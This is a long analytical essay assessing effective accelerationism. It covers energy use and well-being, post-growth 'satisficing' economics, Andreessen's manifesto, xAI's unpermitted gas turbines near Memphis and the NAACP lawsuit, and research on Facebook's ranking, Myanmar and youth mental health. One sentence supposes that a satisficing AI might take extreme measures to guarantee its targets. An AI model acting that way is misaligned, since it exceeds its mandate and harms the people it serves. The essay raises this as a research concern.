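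The other reply is that what matters is total well-being, which depends on how many people there are as well as how well each one lives. If a good life takes 75 GJ a year, ten billion people need 750 billion GJ, and twenty billion need twice as much. Someone who believes that a world with more happy people is better, other things being equal, has a reason to want more energy even if nobody gains from using more than 75 GJ. The founders of e/acc would also count machine minds, which might exist in enormous numbers.

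Moral philosophers disagree about whether additional happy lives make the world better, and data on countries cannot answer that question. There is also no way to tell whether machine minds have well-being, let alone how much energy it would take.

But even someone who cares only about the total should want each life to need less energy. The world now uses roughly 400 billion GJ of final energy a year. At the 15.3 GJ per person that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues calculate as the global average for a decent life, that energy could support about 26 billion people, over three times today's population. At 40 GJ each, it could support ten billion, yet the two worlds would rank equally by total energy use.

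### Enough instead of more

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) draw a political conclusion from research of this kind. They name effective accelerationism as an ideology influencing AI development, and object less to its faith in technology than to its faith in markets. They write that accelerationists want to manage 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system.

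They are post-growth economists, which means they reject GDP growth as a goal for rich countries. They argue that AI developers cannot expect to align AI with human well-being while the economy around them is organized around other goals. They propose satisficing instead, which means setting a threshold for each thing that matters, such as health, education and a stable climate, and trying to meet every threshold without maximizing any one. A surplus of one thing cannot make up for a shortage of another, so a country could not offset bad schools with more electricity.

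O'Neill and colleagues set the thresholds using the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the least that people need and its outer ring marks the most that the planet can bear, and an economy should stay between them. They propose keeping it there with caps on resource use, including limits on data centres' energy use. A cap has a clear advantage over efficiency because people cannot cancel it out by using the savings to do more.

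They also offer some new evidence that more automation may not mean better lives. They compared 417 occupations using two estimates of each one's exposure to automation. With the 2013 estimate, the most exposed jobs were the less satisfying ones. With the 2023 estimate, which covers AI systems like ChatGPT, that pattern weakens or reverses, and the exposed jobs include teaching and therapy. But a job can be exposed to automation without being replaced, and a teacher might be glad to have AI do the marking.

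The programme assumes that extra income does little for well-being once people have met their needs, but research by Killingsworth and by Stevenson and Wolfers counts against this. O'Neill and colleagues could reply that extra income has diminishing returns, which would still favour giving it to poorer people. That is a reason to share the gains from growth, but it does not show that rich countries should stop pursuing growth.

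Nor has anyone seen the programme work on a national scale. *Investigating the path to degrowth on the island of Ikaria, Greece*, a study by researchers sympathetic to degrowth, notes that no country is known to combine high social outcomes with staying within the planet's limits. Post-growth economists can reply that growth has not achieved this either. But governments pay for pensions and hospitals partly out of growth, and, as Verdon points out, people cooperate less when they have to divide a shrinking economy. Poor countries could also suffer if rich ones bought less from them, even though the programme asks only rich countries to give up growth.

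O'Neill and colleagues argue that an AI told to get humanity into the Doughnut is less likely to lead to disaster than one told to maximise GDP. This is probably true, but a satisficing AI might not be as safe as they hope, because it could still take extreme measures if it had to be certain of meeting its thresholds. They offer no model or experiment to show how much the risk would fall.

The oldest objection is that planners cannot know enough to run an economy without relying on prices. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that AGI might solve it by working out what people need and how to provide it efficiently, while citizens choose among the options by direct vote. But much of what planners would need to know does not exist until people face a price and decide what they will give up, so even a powerful computer could not collect it beforehand. Whoever ran the system would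 also have great power over everyone else, which is what many accelerationists fear from regulation.

A government could limit energy demand without adopting the rest of the programme. In *New demand goals for energy and climate resilience*, Bento, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2026) argue that climate goals, which now focus on how countries supply energy, should also include targets for how much they use. A government could leave markets to find ways to meet such a target, and the country could keep growing if it found ways to do more with the same energy.

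## Near-term harms: the Techno-Optimist Manifesto and xAI's power plant near Memphis

National averages can show whether more energy goes with better lives, but not how a new power station affects the people who live next to it. Critics say accelerationists overlook this kind of harm, which companies are already causing in the rush to build AI. Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto shows how a leading accelerationist thinks about risk. It can be compared with the conduct of Elon Musk's company xAI, which powered its Memphis data centres with dozens of gas turbines that had no air permits.

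### Risk in Andreessen's manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) begins with a list of claims that Andreessen calls lies, including that technology takes jobs, threatens health and ruins the environment. He answers some of these in general terms, writing that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a century ago and that technology raises wages by making workers more productive. He does not discuss harm from any particular AI product.

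Marc Andreessen's main statement about risk in the manifesto is that he believes in it, along with "leaps into the unknown". But it matters whether the people exposed to a risk chose it. An investor who loses money on a failed start-up chose to risk that money, but someone who lives beside a badly run factory did not choose the risk it poses to them.

Andreessen writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. The ideas include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the industry's name for dealing with abuse on a platform. He traces many of them to communism. He also lists corruption, monopolies and regulatory capture, which most critics of technology companies oppose too.

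Andreessen's best example is nuclear power. He blames its failure to spread on the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should hold a technology back until they have good evidence that it is safe. Countries that did not build reactors mostly burned coal and gas instead, and the smoke killed people. This serious argument depends on counting deaths from air pollution, which people near a gas-fired power plant also worry about.

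Andreessen then applies the same reasoning to AI. He claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that an AI could have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder". Some delays surely would cost lives, but "any" is too strong. A hospital that spends a month checking an AI system for drug doses may catch an error that would have killed patients. Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI might end, and whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine. 404 Media called Andreessen's opponent a strawman. But the same general-purpose models write advertisements and help with medical research, so a pause in training them would slow both.

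Andreessen relies on markets to correct mistakes, because a seller who loses customers has to change or close. But people who breathe a data centre's exhaust may never have bought anything from its owner, so they cannot put pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create. From this, Andreessen concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. The ratio compares innovators' gains with everyone else's, and does not show how large the losses are or who bears them.

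### What the critics object to

Two of the critics mention effective accelerationism by name. One is Molly White, who writes about the technology industry and criticized both it and effective altruism in *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed in 2023. White argues that both movements assume AGI is close, which leaves little room to discuss the people AI is hurting now. Her examples are biased algorithms, the erosion of artists' rights and "ghost labor" (the hidden and often badly paid work that AI systems depend on). She adds that the distraction is convenient for people who profit from AI.

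A convenient belief can still be true, and White does not estimate how large the near-term harms are. White makes a better argument, close to Torres's, that a large enough hypothetical benefit can be used to justify almost any action. To avoid this, an accelerationist has to say how likely the benefit is and how much sooner faster development would bring it.

In *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, an editorial in *Science*, Okolo (2025) calls e/acc the most prominent form of the belief that AI should advance without restraint. Okolo says effective accelerationists regard stagnation as a greater danger than uncontrolled progress. The editorial proposes "public interest AI", which would be fairer, more sustainable and accountable to voters.

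Other critics object to acceleration more broadly. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo warned about the motto "move fast and break things", which is much older than e/acc and applies to many people who have never used that label.

In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, Powell and Jung (2026) of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a progressive British think tank, accept that Britain and the EU need to build up their AI industries. But they object that ministers measure success by investment and growth and have given little thought to what the AI is for. They call their alternative "directionism": governments should steer AI towards particular public benefits through what they buy, fund and regulate.

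IPPR's evidence also bears on Andreessen's argument. It found that 85% of AI applications aim at general improvements to how organisations work, and only 15% at specific problems in specific sectors. In healthcare, developers have focused much more on treatment and administration than on prevention. If those proportions are typical, a general delay to AI would mostly delay office software. But the figures count applications without measuring their value, and one good drug could be worth more than thousands of tools for summarising meetings.

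Powell and Jung also give accelerationists a selfish reason to care about present harm. They warn that people who see the risks of AI and few of the benefits will demand blunt measures such as a ban on new data centres.

### The turbines

xAI is not an e/acc organisation, and Musk signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. So the case does not show what e/acc supporters do when they run a company. But it is a clear example of a firm that put speed first, and it allows a direct comparison between more energy for AI and harm to particular people.

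xAI's first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, is near Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood. The company installed up to 35 gas turbines there without an air permit. To power its second, Colossus 2, it built a larger power plant less than ten miles away in Southaven, Mississippi.

Most of what the public knows about the Southaven plant comes from its opponents, above all from the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which began a federal lawsuit in April. Two environmental groups, Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), represent the NAACP, the oldest and largest civil rights organisation in the United States. Their lawyers attached emails between xAI's consultants and the state regulator, so some of the details come from xAI's side.

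On 25 July 2025 an xAI executive told the regulator about the company's plans. Four days later the regulator replied that the turbines would not need a permit, and by 1 August the first three were on the site. There were 18 by the end of October and 27 by early January, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts.

The number kept growing after the NAACP sued. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* put it at 33 in May, and Our Tupelo later reported 46. In June, *Musk’s xAI data center continues permitless gas expansion, NAACP says* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reported the NAACP's latest count as at least 57, enough to supply between 738,000 and 950,000 homes.

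Meanwhile, on 10 March 2026, the state's permit board approved a permanent xAI plant on the same site, with 41 turbines and a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. The NAACP (2026) complained that the board had held its hearing on an election day, nearly three hours from Southaven. SELC appealed in April (Hardiman, *XAI Mississippi air permit appealed by SELC*). In an SELC press release (2026), a member of the Safe and Sound Coalition, a residents' group, said officials had "every opportunity to slow this process down".

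An accelerationist can fairly object that Andreessen recommends nuclear power, not gas. He writes in the manifesto that energy need not grow at nature's expense, because fission is already a "silver bullet" for clean power. But xAI had turbines on the ground three days after the regulator's letter. A reactor takes much longer to build, so a company that wants power this year may find that speed conflicts with clean energy.

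### What the plant emits

Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a major source of pollution. A plant like this one counts as major if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of an ordinary pollutant, or at least ten tons a year of a single especially hazardous one. The NAACP estimated how much the first 27 turbines could emit.

| Pollutant | Potential emissions, tons a year | Threshold, tons a year |
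|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1,700 | 250 |
| Carbon monoxide | 580 | 250 |
| Fine particles | 180 | 250 |
| Formaldehyde | 19 | 10 |

Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog, which worsens asthma. Fine particles contribute to heart attacks and early deaths, and formaldehyde can cause cancer. By November 2026 the alleged totals had risen to over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

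These figures are estimates of the plant's potential emissions, which regulators use to decide who needs a permit. Actual emissions will be lower if the plant does not run at full capacity all year. At least nine of the 18 turbines were running when the plaintiffs' photographer flew over with a thermal camera on 31 October 2025.

xAI also fitted some controls. Nitrogen oxides form when a flame is hot enough to make the nitrogen and oxygen in air combine. Water injection cools the flame, so less of the gas forms. Selective catalytic reduction treats the exhaust afterwards, by mixing it with ammonia and passing it over a catalyst that turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. In November 2025 xAI's consultants told the regulator that the company was using the catalytic system on its smaller turbines and water injection on the larger ones.

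According to the NAACP, 14 of the first 27 turbines had the catalytic system by April. Those were the small ones, at 13 megawatts each, and made up 182 of the 495 megawatts of capacity. The other 13 turbines, with 63% of the capacity, had only water injection. The Act would have required xAI to use the best available controls, which the permitting authority chooses case by case after considering their cost.

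The turbines' effect on the air is harder to determine. For several years, monitors in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, have recorded ozone above the federal standard, and the number of high-ozone days has been rising since 2019. The plant cannot have caused this problem, which began six years before it opened, but it can worsen it. Ozone forms downwind as gases react in sunlight, so monitors cannot identify its source. Particle.news' *Mississippi Regulators Approve xAI’s 41-Turbine Gas Plant for Southaven Data Hubs* mentions a University of Tennessee study that linked xAI's earlier turbines to higher pollution in Greater Memphis. Nobody has yet shown that the Southaven plant made a particular person ill.

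### The neighbours

The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and an elementary school is a mile away, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. About 39% of residents in Southaven and more than half in neighbouring Horn Lake are Black. Over a million people live in the wider Memphis area.

The NAACP describes several unnamed members. One, a nurse, rents a home less than a mile from the plant and wears earplugs at night to sleep through the noise. A couple five and a half miles away use their gazebo less and have relatives over less often. They worry about breathing problems that have put one of them in hospital before, and about their relatives, including a mother with lifelong asthma. They have talked about leaving a house that has been in the family for more than 20 years.

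The noise is harder for a sceptic to dismiss than the worries about future illness. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that residents in a separate class action say they lose sleep because of the noise and that it has lowered the value of their homes. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, asked the court to throw out several of those claims, which they said rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

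### The lawsuit

xAI's defence is that it asked the regulator first. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, explains that the regulator regarded the turbines as mobile because they sat on trailers, and as temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. A company that gets such a letter has some reason to feel safe.

The NAACP answered that the trailers make no difference to whether the turbines count as stationary. Under the federal standard for these turbines, one is stationary if it does not propel itself while operating, even if it is mounted on a vehicle "for portability". xAI had also laid concrete pads and built exhaust stacks at least as tall as a three-storey building.

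xAI made broader arguments too. According to Our Tupelo, it claimed that the NAACP could not sue on its members' behalf, that states have the main responsibility for air quality, and that only the executive branch can enforce federal law, so Congress had no right to let citizens sue polluters.

In June the federal government took xAI's side. In a filing quoted by the Mississippi Free Press, the Justice Department wrote that the NAACP "threatens American national, economic, and energy security". DiGangi (2026) reported in *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* that the Defense Department called the data centre critical to national security and revealed that the military had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war.

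Judge Debra Brown ruled against both in October. She let the government join the case but not end it (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it can end the case (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). On 30 October Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the lawsuit. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources, that citizens may sue, and that the regulator's letter does not bind the court.

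The judge did not decide whether xAI had broken the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out. xAI has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case. If the NAACP wins, the judge can order xAI to stop the turbines until it has permits, and can fine it up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation that lasted a year could cost xAI about $45 million.

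Accelerationists who distrust regulators should find the case awkward. The state regulator helped the company. The neighbours who challenged it had the first-hand "local knowledge" that Andreessen praises in his manifesto. xAI argued that only the federal executive should enforce the law, which would concentrate power in Washington.

### The cost of delay

Accelerationists reply that delay also harms people, as in the comparison with penicillin. A recent trial measured one benefit of AI. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind (2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised pupils' maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than pupils typically gain in a year and enough to move a pupil from the middle of a class to ahead of about 60% of it.

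If the tutor reaches a school a month late, most pupils lose little, because they can do the same eight weeks of tutoring later in the year. Pupils who leave school during that month lose the whole gain. Medicines are more like the second case, since a patient who dies while waiting cannot benefit later. The harm from a delay therefore depends on how much of the benefit people lose for good rather than get later.

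A simple comparison shows when a delay is worth it:

h × T > b × d

Here d is the delay in months, and b is the net benefit people permanently lose for each month of delay. The variable h is the monthly harm the developer removes by using the extra time, and T is the number of months that harm would otherwise have continued.

Suppose a product does 100 units of good and 10 units of harm a month, and people never recover the benefit they miss. Delaying its release by a month loses 90 units of net benefit. If the developer uses that month to cut the harm from 10 units to 4, the product does 6 fewer units of harm each month, which makes up for the loss after 15 months. But if the developer would have fixed the problem within six months of release anyway, the delay prevents at most 36 units of harm, less than the 90 units lost. The case for speed is therefore strongest when mistakes are easy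 to correct after release.

A delay can also reveal whether there is any benefit. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at a US university by 0.37 standard deviations. If a new tutor is equally likely to do as well as the one in Sierra Leone or as badly as the one at the university, schools that adopt it at once can expect an average loss of 0.055 standard deviations. Schools that test it first and adopt it only if it works can expect an average gain of 0.13, minus whatever they lose by waiting. These figures are only an illustration, because test scores and course grades are not quite the same thing.

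### Weighing the Southaven plant

The dates at Southaven allow a rough estimate of d. The first turbines arrived on 1 August 2025 and the board approved the permanent plant on 10 March 2026, so waiting for that permit would have taken a little over seven months. Applying earlier might have shortened the wait, but installing the turbines after approval would have added to it.

The benefit, b, is unknown. Grok's users could have used another company's chatbot in the meantime, so they would have lost only the difference between Grok and the next best choice. The military benefit may be larger, but a missile strike is not obviously a benefit, and Andreessen has medical cures in mind when he talks about murder.

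The harm is unknown too, because nobody has published the plant's actual emissions or traced their effects on health. If each ton of nitrogen oxides did $10,000 of damage (an invented figure), 1,700 tons a year would do $17 million. Colossus 2 could easily be worth more than that to its users. Critics should admit that an accelerationist might be right that the total benefit exceeds the harm.

Even so, the benefits go to Grok's users and SpaceX's shareholders, while people in Southaven live with the exhaust and noise. If the benefits outweigh the damage, the people who receive them could pay for it and still be better off. xAI could have fitted the catalytic system to every turbine before starting it, or paid the nearest families to move if they wanted to. Either would have cost money and perhaps delayed the plant by some weeks, but the plant would have supplied about as much energy for AI.

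### Neglect or a different weighing

Someone who has weighed a risk can usually say how big they think it is and what would change their mind. Andreessen does neither in the manifesto, and he lists "risk management" among his enemies, so it is fair to accuse him of neglecting risks. The accusation is less fair to people who hold the ordinary view in e/acc that AI will do more good than harm and that delay is the greater danger. They may misjudge the size of the benefits and harms, but they are weighing them as their critics do, and better evidence about AI tutors, medicines or the Memphis turbines could change their minds.

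xAI did not ignore pollution completely either, since it wrote to the regulator and fitted controls to many of its turbines. But the permit process is where American law requires someone to do the weighing. An applicant has to use a computer model to show that its plant will not push pollution above the federal limits, and residents get a chance to comment before construction begins. The exemption let xAI start its temporary turbines without doing any of this.

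## Facebook and Instagram: what harm was done and how well it is shown

Facebook did not need a permit comparable to an air permit before it entered a new country or changed what its users saw. Critics of e/acc say the results were bad and that AI companies are about to repeat them. Their comparison depends on what social media did, and the evidence is much stronger for some of the claimed harms than for others.

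### Engagement ranking

Meta, which was called Facebook until 2021, owns Facebook and Instagram and earns nearly all its money from advertising. It therefore benefits when people stay longer and come back more often. Friends, groups and pages produce more posts than anyone has time to read, so the company uses engagement ranking, which means it chooses what users see by predicting what will keep them reacting and returning.

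1. Software gathers the posts that a user could see.
2. For each post, a statistical model uses the user's past behaviour to estimate how likely they are to like it, comment on it or share it.
3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, a number of points that Facebook's staff have chosen for that action, and adds up the results.
4. The posts with the highest totals go to the top of the feed.

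The weights that staff choose can completely change the order of posts. In late 2017 users were liking, commenting and resharing less. According to Metz, who saw internal documents for CNN Business, the company responded within weeks by planning a new measure called "meaningful social interactions". When Facebook announced the change in January 2018, it promised more personal connections and fewer posts from brands and news outlets (Associated Press, *A look at Facebook's changes over the years in what you see*, 2018).

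*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, lists the points each interaction earned as of that month. A like earned one point, a reshare five, a reaction emoji (such as a heart or an angry face) five, and a comment between 15 and 30. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook treated the extra effort of choosing an emoji as a sign of stronger feeling.

Suppose a user might see a friend's holiday photo or a stranger's argument about politics. The probabilities here are invented.

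| Action | Points | Holiday photo | Political argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 4% | 8% |
| Comment | 15 | 1% | 6% |
| Reshare | 5 | 0% | 2% |
| **Score** | | **0.65** | **1.45** |

If every action earned one point, the photo would outscore the argument by 0.35 to 0.21. With Facebook's weights, the argument easily outscores the photo. It would still do so if reactions earned nothing, because it attracts more comments, and a furious comment can earn as many points as a kind one.

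Publishers soon noticed that posts that started arguments did well. Jonah Peretti, who ran BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post on things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while his company's posts about animals and self-care struggled. The Wall Street Journal (2021) points out that BuzzFeed had built its business on viral posts, so Peretti was not a neutral witness. But Facebook's own researchers also found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it worked, according to Journal reporting cited in Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). This is another example of Goodhart's law, because Facebook used comments as a proxy for closeness between friends and publishers learned to provoke them.

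Facebook replied that America's partisan divisions have a much longer history, as Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports. That is true, but the researchers made a narrower claim about what people were posting. Some employees had worried about rewarding anger. Facebook eventually cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, with no effect on engagement, according to the blog post *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*. Cutting it earlier would apparently have harmed the company very little.

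Experimental evidence on the effects of ranking is more mixed. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, studied about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram for three months, giving some of them a feed with the newest posts first. Users with this feed spent much less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw fewer insults. However, they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its normal feed around the election, so the comparison may have understated the effect of its usual ranking.

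In a 2025 study, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days. Changing how many hostile partisan posts people saw shifted their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Feed ranking can therefore affect political hostility, though nobody has shown that it caused most of the hostility in America.

### Myanmar

The most serious accusation against Facebook concerns Myanmar, where soldiers drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country in 2017.

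Military governments had kept Myanmar almost entirely offline. In 2012 about one person in a hundred used the internet. The government then admitted foreign phone companies, and the price of a SIM card fell from hundreds of dollars to about $1.50. Facebook was more or less the whole internet for many of its users there. By 2018 an estimated 20 million of the country's 50 million people used it, according to GNI (2018), an association of technology companies and human rights groups.

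Facebook did not hire moderators nearly that fast. A 2018 Reuters investigation found that only two Burmese speakers were reviewing reported posts in early 2015. By June 2018 a contractor in Kuala Lumpur had about 60 people doing this work, or one for every 300,000 users. Software was not much help either. Facebook's automatic translation turned a call in Burmese to kill Muslims into a remark about rainbows.

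People who knew Myanmar had warned Facebook of the danger there. Aela Callan, a documentary filmmaker, raised the problem of hate speech with a senior executive in November 2013. In July 2014, a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay that killed two people. In 2015, David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the site could play the role in Myanmar that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

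In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began burning villages and killing civilians. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A year later, a UN fact-finding mission called an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative and said prosecutors should investigate senior generals for genocide. It described Facebook as a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate and judged the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission did not determine how much violence the posts had caused, and asked for an independent investigation of this.

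Facebook had meanwhile paid the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. According to its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), BSR did the work from May to September 2018 and kept editorial control. Writing on Facebook's behalf in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted BSR's conclusion that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

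*Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a response on the international law blog Opinio Juris, called the report by the consultancy BSR "anodyne" and disputed press accounts that treated it as a confession. The criticism has some force, because BSR's own summary, *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, emphasised the public's limited digital literacy and "a minority of users" who wanted to incite violence. Both were real problems, but Facebook knew about them and kept growing in Myanmar.

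It is well established that Facebook carried a great deal of hate speech against the Rohingya, that Myanmar's army ran covert accounts to spread it, and that the company was slow to act. It did not remove the accounts of the army's commander-in-chief and other officers until August 2018. It is much less clear how many deaths Facebook would have prevented by acting sooner. The army had driven out large numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and again in the early 1990s, long before social media, and soldiers under orders did much of the killing in 2017.

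The role of engagement ranking is also uncertain. Facebook introduced the new comment weights several months after the massacres, so they cannot have contributed. But it was already ranking posts by predicted reactions, and Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had contributed substantially to the atrocities. Amnesty relied partly on internal documents about how the company's products worked in general, which make the claim plausible but provide little evidence of how large the contribution was.

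Research on Rwanda, which Madden compares with Myanmar, offers a possible way to measure Facebook's effect on the violence. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared Rwandan villages that could receive a notorious radio station with similar villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributed about 10% of the overall violence to the broadcasts. To make a similar estimate for Myanmar, researchers would need to find places or periods in which people lost access to Facebook for reasons unrelated to the conflict.

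An accelerationist can add that Facebook gave people in Myanmar news their government did not control. After the army seized power in February 2021, protesters used Facebook to organise, and the generals blocked it within days. This was a real benefit, but Facebook would not have reduced it by hiring more Burmese speakers in 2014.

### Students and adults who left Facebook

The evidence on mental health is better in one respect, because researchers have compared similar people with and without social media.

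Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to student health surveys. If poor mental health rises by 0.10 units at a college that has just received Facebook, and by 0.015 at a similar college still waiting for it, the difference of 0.085 is an estimate of Facebook's effect. Subtracting the second rise from the first removes the effect of anything that affected both colleges equally, such as a recession.

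Braghieri and his colleagues found that students' mental health deteriorated by 0.085 standard deviations. Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, puts the increase in depression at 9% and in generalised anxiety disorder at 12%. If 100 students in 1,000 would otherwise have been depressed, Facebook's arrival would have raised the number to about 109. Braghieri and his colleagues think this was probably because students compared themselves with others who seemed to be having a better time.

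Facebook had no like button in those years and, for most of the period, no News Feed, so engagement ranking cannot explain the result. The result is good evidence that social media can harm mental health, but it also suggests that replacing the algorithm would not remove all of the harm.

In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied 2,743 American Facebook users and offered some of them $102 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. A much larger experiment before the 2020 election covered both Facebook and Instagram, and compared participants who deactivated for six weeks with a control group that deactivated for one.

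| Platform and year | People | Improvement in well-being, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 2,743 | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 0.041 |

These effects are small. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people past about two of the others. In 2018 the people who left Facebook also gained about an hour a day and became less polarised on political issues, but they knew less about the news. The benefit of leaving Instagram was concentrated among women under 25. All the participants were adults, so the experiments do not directly measure the effects on a 13-year-old.

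### Haidt and the sceptics

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made the best-known case against social media in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He argues that childhood changed between 2010 and 2015, when teenagers moved their social lives onto smartphones. They slept less, saw less of their friends in person and found it harder to concentrate. Over roughly the same period, teenage mental health worsened sharply. In 2010 about 12% of American girls aged 12 to 17 reported a major depressive episode in the past year, and by 2021, 29% did. Haidt finds similar trends in several other rich countries.

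Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed the book in *Nature* and argued that the science does not support it. Most studies find small or mixed associations, and some suggest that young people who are already unhappy use social media more. She named other possible causes of distress, including economic hardship, discrimination and school shootings. A committee of the US National Academies had concluded in December 2023 that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health at the population level.

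Sceptics often cite a 2019 analysis of more than 355,000 adolescents by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, which found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06 (the square root of 0.004), which is small but could still affect many people. If one teenager in ten was already depressed and social media shifted everyone's symptoms by 0.06 standard deviations, the share would rise to about 11.1%, or an extra 11,000 in a million teenagers. Haidt and his colleague Jean Twenge object that the analysis lumps social media together with television, and say the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily.

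However, a shift of that size cannot account for Haidt's whole trend. If symptoms follow a bell curve, raising the share of depressed girls from 12% to 29% takes a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations, ten times the effect Allcott found for leaving Facebook in 2020. Haidt reasonably answers that a few weeks away from one platform cannot undo years of change in how everyone socialises. A girl who quits alone may miss out because her friends are still online.

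Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found evidence of such a trap among American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if everyone else kept using it, but they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to give it up. For Instagram, the amounts were $47 and $10. These results are a problem for accelerationists who treat a product's popularity as proof that it makes people better off, though they do not show that TikTok makes anyone depressed.

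Studies published since the start of 2025 conflict on whether social media use harms children's mental health. Jason Nagata and colleagues followed 11,876 American children from the age of nine or ten, and found that those whose social media use increased had more symptoms of depression a year later. Children whose symptoms increased did not go on to use social media more, which counts against the idea that unhappiness simply drives children online. But a University of Manchester team followed more than 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no evidence that heavier use led to later anxiety or depression.

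Reviews and trials of breaks from social media are equally hard to reconcile. In 2025, Laura Lemahieu and colleagues combined ten experiments with a total of 4,674 participants and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. The same year, a study in *JAMA Network Open* reported that young adults' symptoms of depression fell by about a quarter after a week with less social media. But its 295 participants had chosen to take the break, and there was no control group, so some would probably have felt better anyway.

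A better test would randomly assign whole groups of teenagers, so that friends cut back together. Orben and Dan Lewer have planned one in Bradford, England, with about 4,000 pupils. The evidence so far supports a small average harm, probably larger for some girls and young women, but does not show that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression.

### The trials of 2026

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, partly because Section 230, a 1996 law, protects companies from liability for what users post. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury awarded $3 million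 in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

New Mexico won far more. A jury there found that Meta had violated the state's consumer law 75,000 times and imposed a $375 million penalty. In August a judge ruled that the company had also created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports the judge's finding that endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications had contributed to depression, self-harm and suicide risk among young people. Meta said it would appeal. The two sums total $942 million, less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) gives as roughly $60 billion.

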